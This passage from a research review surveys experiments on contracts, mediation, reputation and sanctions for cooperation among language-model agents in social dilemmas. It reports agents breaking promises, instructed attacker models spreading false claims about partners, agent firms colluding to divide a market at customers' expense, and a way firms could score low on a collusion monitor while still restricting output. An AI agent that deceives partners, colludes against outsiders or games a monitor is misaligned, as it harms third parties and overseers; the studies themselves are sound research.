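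The messages were similarly flawed because no model decided what to send, and both sides received the same ready-made promise. The penalties and side payments had no stated size, so we can't check whether they were large enough to outweigh the gain from defecting.

The averages are weak evidence about the interaction because they combine games in which a mechanism should work with games in which it should fail, and because they measure how models react to a description of an institution. The average gain also varied between models, from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

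### How a story changes the conflict

With the stories, five of the 15 models reached mutual cooperation more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, cooperated mutually in 98 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 70 percent of the Stag Hunts. When it saw only the payoffs, the rates were 0 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 90 percent in the Stag Hunt.

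Averaging over the 14 models tested both ways, we find that removing the story matters a great deal for the interaction.

| What the models saw | Mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt | Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Extra room for an institution in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story | 59% | 50% | 9 points |
| Payoffs only | 48% | 3% | 45 points |

An institution that always produced cooperation would therefore have a slightly larger effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the experimenter presented the games as stories, and a much larger effect if they were presented as bare numbers. The baseline in these comparisons is agents who cannot communicate, so the effects are upper limits on what the institution could add in each game when agents can already talk.

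This is likely because the stories describe harm to other people, and a model that cares about that harm doesn't face the conflict of interest in the payoff table. Cobben and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models and found that appeals to the player's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the joint outcome was poor, while appeals to total welfare were 21 points more common when it was good. These are correlations, but they fit the large drop in cooperation when the stories were removed.

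In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, success fell by an average of 10.6 points when the prompt added numerical payoffs to the story. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

Llama 3.2 3B succeeded in all the No Conflict games that had a story and in none that gave only the payoffs, although the same option was best for both sides. It was probably choosing by the option's label, so its defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence that it became more selfish as conflict grew.

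An experimenter should present the decision as the agents will see it in practice. If the two trading agents will see only query counts and response times, a test that describes angry customers and failed orders could make an institution look unnecessary.

### Enforced institutions in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues built their institutions into the program that ran the games, so a contract actually changed the points. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which they counted as two. The models date from May 2024 to December 2025 and played in every possible combination.

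Two of the four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game from the first section. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2 points and the other seller gets the lower price minus 2 points, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the fourth, the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

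With no institution, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. This included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated in 75 percent of Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma stories. The table shows the share of the possible gain achieved under each institution, where 0 percent is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff if everyone cooperates. We calculated the figures for individual games from the average points.

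| Institution | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, own games only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

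In theory, all of these institutions can sustain full cooperation, although reputation needs a complete enough record. The differences between the institutions therefore come largely from how the models used them.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game are equally severe by the measures in the second section, because greed and fear each equal the gain from mutual cooperation in both games. The minimum chance of another round is also 0.5 in both, and the experiment used 0.8. Yet repetition achieved 77 percent of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma and only 33 percent in the public goods game, a difference that couldn't have been predicted from conflict of interest alone. A player in the public goods game has two partners and can't punish one for defecting without also hurting the other.

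Mediation also did worse in the public goods game, while contracts did not. The agents' proposals help explain this difference. The mediators that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 proposed often failed to make cooperation stable, and GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently even when a good mediator won the vote. Of the contracts proposed in that game, 94 percent made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, so an agent under such a contract could choose well without predicting their choices.

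Reputation failed for a different reason. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. An agent treated this way has little to gain from a good reputation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when agents saw only the record of each player's own games, they achieved 54 percent of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 0.7, but 32 percent when it was 0.9. A longer future should have made a good reputation more valuable, so stronger incentives would probably not have fixed the problem.

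### The same institutions in a Stag Hunt

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt as a check on their main results, so we can compare the same institutions there and in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 2 points in their Prisoner's Dilemma and, judging by the highest averages, 5 points in their Stag Hunt. The table shows the average points and how much of the shortfall from full cooperation each institution removed.

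| Institution | Prisoner's Dilemma, points | Shortfall removed | Stag Hunt, points | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | – | 3.67 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 1.36 | 29% | 4.89 | 92% |
| Reputation, own games only | 1.41 | 34% | 4.96 | 97% |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 75% | 4.79 | 84% |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 82% | 4.71 | 78% |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 83% | 4.33 | 50% |

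Contracts were more effective in the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation was far more effective in the Stag Hunt, and mediation worked about equally well in both. These results do not support the claim that institutions in general help more as conflict grows, but they fit the narrower claim that conflict matters most for institutions that remove the gain from defecting, as contracts do. Reputation provides a record of past behaviour, which can reassure agents, and reassurance is what they need in a Stag Hunt.

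Contracts did poorly in the Stag Hunt mainly because of two models. GPT-4o averaged 3.25 points without an institution and 3.53 with contracts, while Qwen went from 3.56 to 3.53. Both models averaged above 4.3 with every other institution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 3.53 to 4.75 with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. If so, newer models might do as well with contracts in the Stag Hunt as with any other institution, and the difference between the two games would shrink. The researchers ran each combination only three times, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

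None of these experiments included a version with talk alone. Talk might have solved the Stag Hunt by itself, in which case the institutions would have added nothing there. The mediation and contract versions also let agents signal their intentions. An agent that proposes and votes for a contract rewarding cooperation gives its partner some reason to expect cooperation. To separate this effect from that of the contract, an experimenter could keep the proposals and votes but not enforce the winning contract.

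Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored highest. The simulation started with equal numbers of each model and ran for 1,000 steps.

| Game | Final average with no institution | Final average with repetition, mediation or contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 1.98 to 2.00 |

Competition between models raised the Stag Hunt score to its maximum without an institution, because models that hunted stag earned more as their partners did the same. Institutions therefore added nothing to the score, and the maximum score shows that the agents did not need them to cooperate in this game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, competition eliminated the remaining cooperation unless an institution was in place, so institutions produced almost all of the possible gain.

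This is the best support for the original claim in these experiments, but it depends on the starting population. If most of the six models had hunted hare, selection would have favoured hare hunters, and an institution might then have been the only way to get cooperation. The simulation also reused the payoffs from games the models had already played, so it shows which models would spread rather than how a model would learn.

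### Contracts between agents that need each other

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) compares binding contracts with promises that agents are free to break. Two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board of coloured squares and try to reach the opposite corner. Entering a square uses up one chip of the same colour. One agent has mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. An agent that reaches its goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't gets nothing.

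The agents can promise to spend chips on each other's later moves. On 20 of the 80 boards, each agent needs exactly two chips from the other. If both keep their promises and take the shortest route, each finishes with 70 points. An agent whose partner has already spent chips on its moves can instead keep its own two chips and finish with 80, leaving its partner with nothing. Defecting therefore earns an agent 10 extra points, which is small compared with the 70 that each gains if both keep their promises.

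The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and two Qwen3 models, all released in 2025. Each played against a copy of itself, usually once per board. Across all boards, agents failed to provide 32 percent of the chips they had promised, either by choice or because they had run out. The rate was 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 percent for the smaller Qwen3 model.

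In the versions with contracts, the agents could first negotiate for up to eight turns. One kind of contract turned their agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. The other kept the agreement in ordinary language, and on every turn a separate model read the whole negotiation to decide whether the agreement covered the next move.

| Version | Boards where both agents reached the goal, when each needed the other |
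|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract in code | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

Contracts written in code raised what the agents achieved by 18 percentage points over promises alone. The extra negotiation probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because agents with contracts in ordinary language negotiated in the same way and did worse than agents with promises alone.

The ordinary-language contracts seem to have failed because agents relied on them too much. Both kinds of contract covered an average of 2.6 squares per game, but a pair of agents needed help with four, so they still had to make other deals. They accepted 1.4 further promises per game when the contract was in code and only 0.7 when it was in ordinary language. When agents with ordinary-language contracts turned down a deal, they cited the contract 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for agents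 with contracts in code. This suggests an institution's form can matter as much as whether there is one, even when the incentives are the same.

On another 40 boards, the red agent could reach its goal alone but the blue agent could not. The red agent lost 5 points for every chip it gave away unless it got something in return, so it had less reason to help than on the boards where each agent needed the other. Contracts in code raised the blue agent's average score by 68 percent, but the red agent's score did not change significantly. With promises alone, no model found a deal on these boards that left both agents better off than if they had never interacted. Such deals were possible, for example if the blue agent covered more of the red agent's moves than the red agent covered in return.

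The three types of board differ in how much the agents depend on each other, which affects the value of cooperation as well as the conflict, so they should not be read as a scale of conflict. On the remaining 20 boards, neither agent needed help, so a contract had little to add and the agents' interests hardly clashed. Where each agent needed the other, they had more to gain from a contract but only a modest temptation to break it. To isolate the effect of conflict, an experimenter could keep the same board and change only the value of a leftover chip. Raising that value from 1 point to 10 would raise an agent's gain from breaking its promise from 2 points to 20.

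### One agent for everyone

A group can also avoid conflict between agents by sharing a single agent. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings with shared resources and found that groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

A shared agent resembles a mediator to which every user has delegated. It may do better because it has no reason to take resources from one user to benefit another, and that advantage should grow with the conflict of interest. But it may also do better because it doesn't have to exchange information or plan with other agents, which would help just as much in a Stag Hunt. Researchers could help separate these explanations by repeating the comparison with so much of each resource that no user's consumption affects the others. If the shared agent still did better, competition for the resource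 could not be the reason.

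## How institutions fail when the conflict is sharp

In the shared database game, an agent does best (3 points) when it exceeds the limit and its partner doesn't. It would therefore prefer a rule that binds only its partner. The temptation to exceed the limit is what makes a fine valuable, but it also gives each agent a reason to stay outside the scheme, vote against it, leave others to enforce it, or defect in ways the rule doesn't cover. Agents in a Stag Hunt have no such reason, because each does best when everyone follows the rule.

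Self-interest doesn't explain every failure, though. In several experiments, agents weakened or misused an institution in ways that also cost them points.

### Refusing to join

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let agents choose whether to live under sanctions. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. In one group, members could then pay 1 token either to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away from them. The prompts set no goal, so each model had to choose its own.

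| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69% |

The models that most readily joined the group with sanctions were mostly those that needed them least. Llama and DeepSeek had no free-riders to punish and used their tokens almost entirely for rewards. The o1-mini agents, which did need sanctions, gradually left that group and stopped contributing. One wrote that without enforcement, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

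Staying out of the sanctioning group did not benefit o1-mini, which averaged 39.8 tokens a round against Llama's 46.8. Agents outside the group got no share of its pot, so they could exploit only each other. In the human experiment that this one copies, many people also avoided sanctions at first, but about 93 percent chose them by the end. They could see that the sanctioning group was doing better. An o1-mini agent played only with copies of itself, so it may rarely have seen a successful sanctioning group. Mixing o1-mini with Llama agents would test this explanation.

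The experiment used models available in early 2025, and it is weak evidence that reasoning in general makes agents avoid institutions. In a 2026 experiment described below, more reasoning made agents better at adopting the rules they needed.

### Refusing to legislate

Agents may also have to write the rules. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared two ways to write rules for groups of six copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In one, the agents proposed rules every ten rounds and adopted them by majority vote. In the other, a search program repeatedly altered a set of rules, tested the changes in simulated games and kept the versions that scored best.

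The agents deliberated in 30 runs across three settings and never proposed that members pay to punish each other. In 29 of the runs, they adopted penalties that an authority would have to apply, such as automatic deductions from anyone who contributed too little. No such authority existed, so nobody made the deductions. In the public goods game, the search program produced a rule that each agent contribute all 10 of its tokens and another that it spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less. The search program's rules scored 0.47 on a measure combining wealth, survival and lack of conflict, compared with 0.38 for the agents' own rules and 0.34 for no rules.

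Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a reluctance to legislate sanctions against one's own group. Yet the agents spent nothing on punishment in any of the public goods runs. They may have contributed because of the threat of punishment, or because they were instructed to. Testing the search program's rules without the punishment would show which explanation is right.

Rules from outside can also go out of date. When the researchers lowered the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, each contribution destroyed value, but agents under the search program's rules kept contributing. They scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for agents that wrote their own rules and 0.51 for agents with none. The researchers suggest starting with rules from a search and letting agents amend them, but have not tested this approach.

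Leaving a penalty unenforced is an avoidable mistake. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write laws as computer code, and the simulation carries out any law that wins a majority. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven units of fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm tested eight models, running each version of the simulation five times per model.

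When fish were plentiful, letting agents make laws raised the share of groups with no starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent, though the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable catch was only 28 units, enough for four agents, and laws raised the share only from 0 to 2.5 percent. Across all versions, 17 percent of proposed laws would have reduced the number of agents to feed by removing a named agent, but only 1.6 percent of these passed.

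Self-interest explains part of this. In the harshest version, agents voted for their own removal 6 percent of the time. But even agents that would have stayed, and stood to gain, voted in favour only 18 percent of the time. Many of the proposals were also drastic. Of the 118 that named agents to remove, 91 would have removed at least two, when removing one from a full lake would have balanced supply and demand.

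To find out why voters rejected removal laws, Rehm varied when one such law would take effect. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Most voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had understood the law. A version that removed an unnamed agent at once passed 15 percent of the time, which suggests that the delay mattered more than the name.

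With the delay, agents approved the law equally often whether it would remove them or another agent, because the ballot did not show which agent it would remove. This is a reason to agree on penalties before anyone knows who will be penalized. The two trading agents, for example, could agree on the fine for flooding the database before either has an urgent job to run.

Two other changes each raised survival without starvation in the harshest version to 27.5 percent. One let the models reason for longer, and all 11 successful groups removed members. The other gave the group 100 units in savings, enough to feed one agent for 14 rounds. The savings reduced the conflict itself because groups no longer had to choose a member to remove, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five agents. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised survival only to 15 percent, which was not a statistically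 significant improvement.

### Punishing the wrong agents

Agents with the power to punish may use it badly. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) repeated a well-known human experiment with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. Four players each had 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In one version, players could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else.

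The punishment was strong enough in principle to deter agents from keeping their tokens. An agent that kept all 20 gained 12 by doing so, and five punishment points would have cost it 15. The option to punish raised people's average contribution in the last round from 3 tokens to about 15, but it lowered the models' average by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, depending on model size.

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Some people also punish generous players, often in revenge, but these models showed little sign of retaliating. The largest model correctly punished low contributors more, but still gained nothing. Teo warns that the choice of targets was unstable and that the program counted unreadable answers as zero punishment. The models are also small and old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

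Punishment can also cost more than it brings in. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' single run with o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, agents contributed 12.6 tokens a round on average but ended up with 37, fewer than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each point of punishment destroyed four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) warns that punishment can cascade and that agents may fail to repair relations afterwards. It argues that sanctions should be proportionate and reversible, and that developers should test a model inside the institution it will use. An automatic fine avoids two of the problems above, because no agent chooses whom to punish or pays to do so.

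### Too many steps

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared seven institutions with talk alone in a simulated market. Agents could talk in every version. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each needed unit it consumed. It could defect by taking its partner's goods without delivering its own. The market ran for 200 rounds, and after round 50 the researchers gradually added 16 programs that always defected.

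| Version | What it added to talk | Points per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Two agents can hand their trade to a program that carries it out | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents choose their trading partners | 1,352 |
| Governance | An outside monitor warns, fines and suspends defectors | 1,288 |
| Talk only | Nothing | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed agreements with a 6-point penalty for breach | 1,130 |
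| Reputation | A public score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Agents pay 1 point to accuse a defector | 852 |
| Private sanctions | Agents pay 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

Four of the seven institutions did worse than talk alone. Contracts, which worked best in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, cut the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717. With mediation, there were 8,330 trades.

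In Tewolde and colleagues' games, agents voted on a contract before playing. Here, they had to propose, review, sign and carry out a new contract for each deal. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. The fixed penalty may have been too small for large deals, because an agent that kept three units and exchanged them for goods it needed would gain 9 points and lose 6 to the penalty. Honest agents also had little reason to sign, since they would have delivered anyway.

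Using the mediator took one extra action and cost nothing, and agents used it for 58 percent of trades. A standing contract covering every trade between two agents might have reduced friction in the same way.

The number of trades is a poor measure of success, however, because some of the trades with talk alone were thefts. Mediation led to a third fewer trades than talk alone, but honest agents earned 29 percent more. Contracts reduced trade by 78 percent but earnings by only 7 percent.

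Ng and Shen blame the poor result of private sanctions on agents leaving punishment to others. This cannot be the whole explanation. Agents that never punished should have done as well as those with talk alone, but they earned 40 percent less even in the first 50 rounds, before any attackers arrived. Punishment between honest agents, or fear of it, seems a likelier cause.

The researchers then tried to defeat the mediator by replacing the simple defectors with language models instructed to do harm. The most effective attackers flooded the market with tempting offers and sent private messages that combined a true fact about a past trade with a false claim about a partner's motives. Earnings fell by 13 percent. Agents can still refuse to trade with each other under a mediator, which can only guarantee that they complete a trade.

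All these results come from one model and one run of each version, so small differences mean little. The first set of instructed attackers even raised honest agents' earnings by 14 percent, apparently by giving them more partners.

### Vetoes

Contracts and mediators often need everyone's consent, which protects each agent but lets any one of them block the agreement. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of a model each represent a different group. One copy proposed a plan, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group got a fallback payoff.

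In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played twice under each voting rule, copies of GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 plans by majority vote. All 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. When a plan needed all three votes, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone. All 12 games included a plan from which all three groups would gain, so requiring unanimity prevented harm but usually left the groups with the fallback.

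A second experiment, with 60 games and the model Qwen3-Next-80B, shows where the good deals went. The table gives the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

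The second group vetoed the offer, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have earned 57 with a plan that benefited everyone, but it tried for 77 and got 41. Across the experiment, voters approved all 37 offers that helped every group, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the 83 others. The compromises failed because the proposer did not put them to a vote, not because the voters made mistakes.

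Telling the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised the number of agreements from 6 to 31 out of 60 games. Choosing a plan at random would have done about as well, since two of the four plans would benefit everyone. Putting the second group's request to a vote would probably have worked better, because in all 60 games that group requested a plan that would benefit everyone.

The vetoed plan also had the highest total payoff. If the proposer could have promised the second group 10 of its 77 points, the three would have received 67, 43 and 71, all more than the fallback. Side payments can therefore secure agreement to a deal that would otherwise be vetoed.

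### What a contract leaves out

A contract can tie payments only to things someone can check. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limits what any institution can achieve with self-interested agents.

Suppose two firms' agents develop software together. A contract can require both to take part, but nobody can observe how much effort each makes. The contract has to treat a hard-working agent and a lazy one alike, so each gains by doing the minimum. More generally, an institution must apply the same rule to situations it cannot tell apart, even if the best action differs between them. Huang and colleagues assume that under any available rule, there are some situations where the best joint outcome is not an equilibrium for self-interested agents. The agents then get less than the highest possible total in those situations, so their average total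 is also below the highest possible. The conference version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* describes this as a loss that "no common mechanism can eliminate".

The proof depends on this assumption, which, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, fails if contracts can cover everything relevant or if payments for the right outcome can be as large as necessary. It can also fail when agents have information that the contract lacks. Suppose the shared database is quiet on half of all days, and that on those days each agent gets 3 points for querying freely and 2 for holding back, whatever the other does. If the contract always enforces the limit, each agent loses a point on every quiet day. But the contract could lift the limit whenever both agents agree that the day is quiet. On a busy day, neither would agree, because free use by both would bring each agent 1 point instead of 2. This solution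 doesn't work for hidden effort, because each agent still gains by shirking.

Huang and colleagues tested the argument with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They added a hidden choice between high and low effort to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Some agents could not communicate, some discussed and approved an agreement they knew nobody would enforce, and others negotiated a contract that a program enforced. The table shows how often the agents reached the highest total payoff.

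| Game and instruction | No talk | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, maximise own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Stag Hunt, maximise own payoff | 15% | 17% | 32% |
| Stag Hunt, no instruction | 28% | 94% | 82% |
| Stag Hunt, maximise the group's total | 100% | 99.5% | 97.7% |

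Selfish agents with an enforced contract cooperated in the way the contract could check in 82 percent of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98 percent in the Stag Hunt. But they often chose low effort, which the contract could not check. Hidden effort therefore created a temptation to put in less effort even in the Stag Hunt.

The results for agents without instructions challenge the claim that the Prisoner's Dilemma needs an institution, because an unenforced agreement worked as well for them as an enforced contract. For selfish agents, enforcement added 29 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 15 in the Stag Hunt, as the claim predicts. Whether agents needed enforcement depended on their goals as well as the payoffs.

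Contracts can also be too strict. In a fishing simulation where agents could always talk, enforced contracts reduced the total catch when the lake's growth was predictable. The agents set limits well below what the lake could sustain. When a contract was provably inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12 percent of rounds.

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents that value others' welfare. Such agents have a reason to work hard even when nobody can check. The near-perfect scores in the table are only modest evidence for this, because the researchers told those agents to maximise the total. The models followed that instruction, but this doesn't show that training could give them lasting values.

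Such agents are also easy to exploit. In the database game, an agent that gives its partner's points more than half the weight of its own will keep to the limit even if the partner floods the database. It then gets 0 points and its partner gets 3. Huang and colleagues report that one selfish agent can cause a group to collapse while earning more than the others. Users who choose agents by their scores would then switch to the selfish one, as in Tewolde and colleagues' simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

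The researchers suggest that agents inspect each other's code or instructions before agreeing to cooperate. This check would itself be an institution, and it could miss selfish agents because a model may not follow the instructions in its prompt. But a group that can verify its members' values and exclude selfish agents has to anticipate fewer situations when it writes its contracts.

### Cooperation against outsiders

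So far, cooperation has been good for everyone whose payoffs we counted. Two competing firms also face a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. Both earn more if they both restrict their output, but each is tempted to sell more. If they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents running firms that sold the same two products. Each firm chose how much of each product to sell, and prices fell as total sales rose. The agents could not talk, but they could see past sales and prices. Firms in such markets can collude by specialising in different products.

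We can calculate the effect of dividing the market from the demand and costs in an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which this one follows. Each firm makes one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Each earns a profit of about 1,444 a round if they compete and 1,800 if they divide the market. Dividing the market would look like a success if we measured welfare only by the agents' payoffs, because the two firms together gain about 711, but their customers lose about 889.

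The researchers compared three versions with pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running each version 90 times. The firms had no rules in the first version, and their prompts prohibited collusion in the second. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion and responded with a warning, then a fine, then a temporary suspension. Firms that stopped colluding could return to good standing.

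Without rules, collusion averaged 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and half of all runs reached the most severe level. Monitoring and penalties reduced the average to 1.8 and the share of runs at that level to 5.6 percent. A written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion.

In our example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round, so if the monitor catches a colluding firm half the time, the penalty must be at least 711 to deter collusion. The written prohibition carried no penalty, so it left the incentive to collude unchanged. Agents do sometimes follow written rules. In Niranjani and colleagues' study, they followed a rule to contribute 10 tokens even when contributing destroyed value. That rule named an exact action, which may have made it easier to follow.

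The collusion scale measures how far firms specialise in and dominate individual products, which is also what the program penalised. Firms could therefore score lower by selling some of both products while still restricting total output. A regulator should also check prices and what customers gain.

The institutions that help agents trust each other can make collusion worse. Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can sustain an outcome in which these two firms divide the market. Whoever sets up an institution for a group of agents therefore has to decide first whether the people outside the group want those agents to cooperate.
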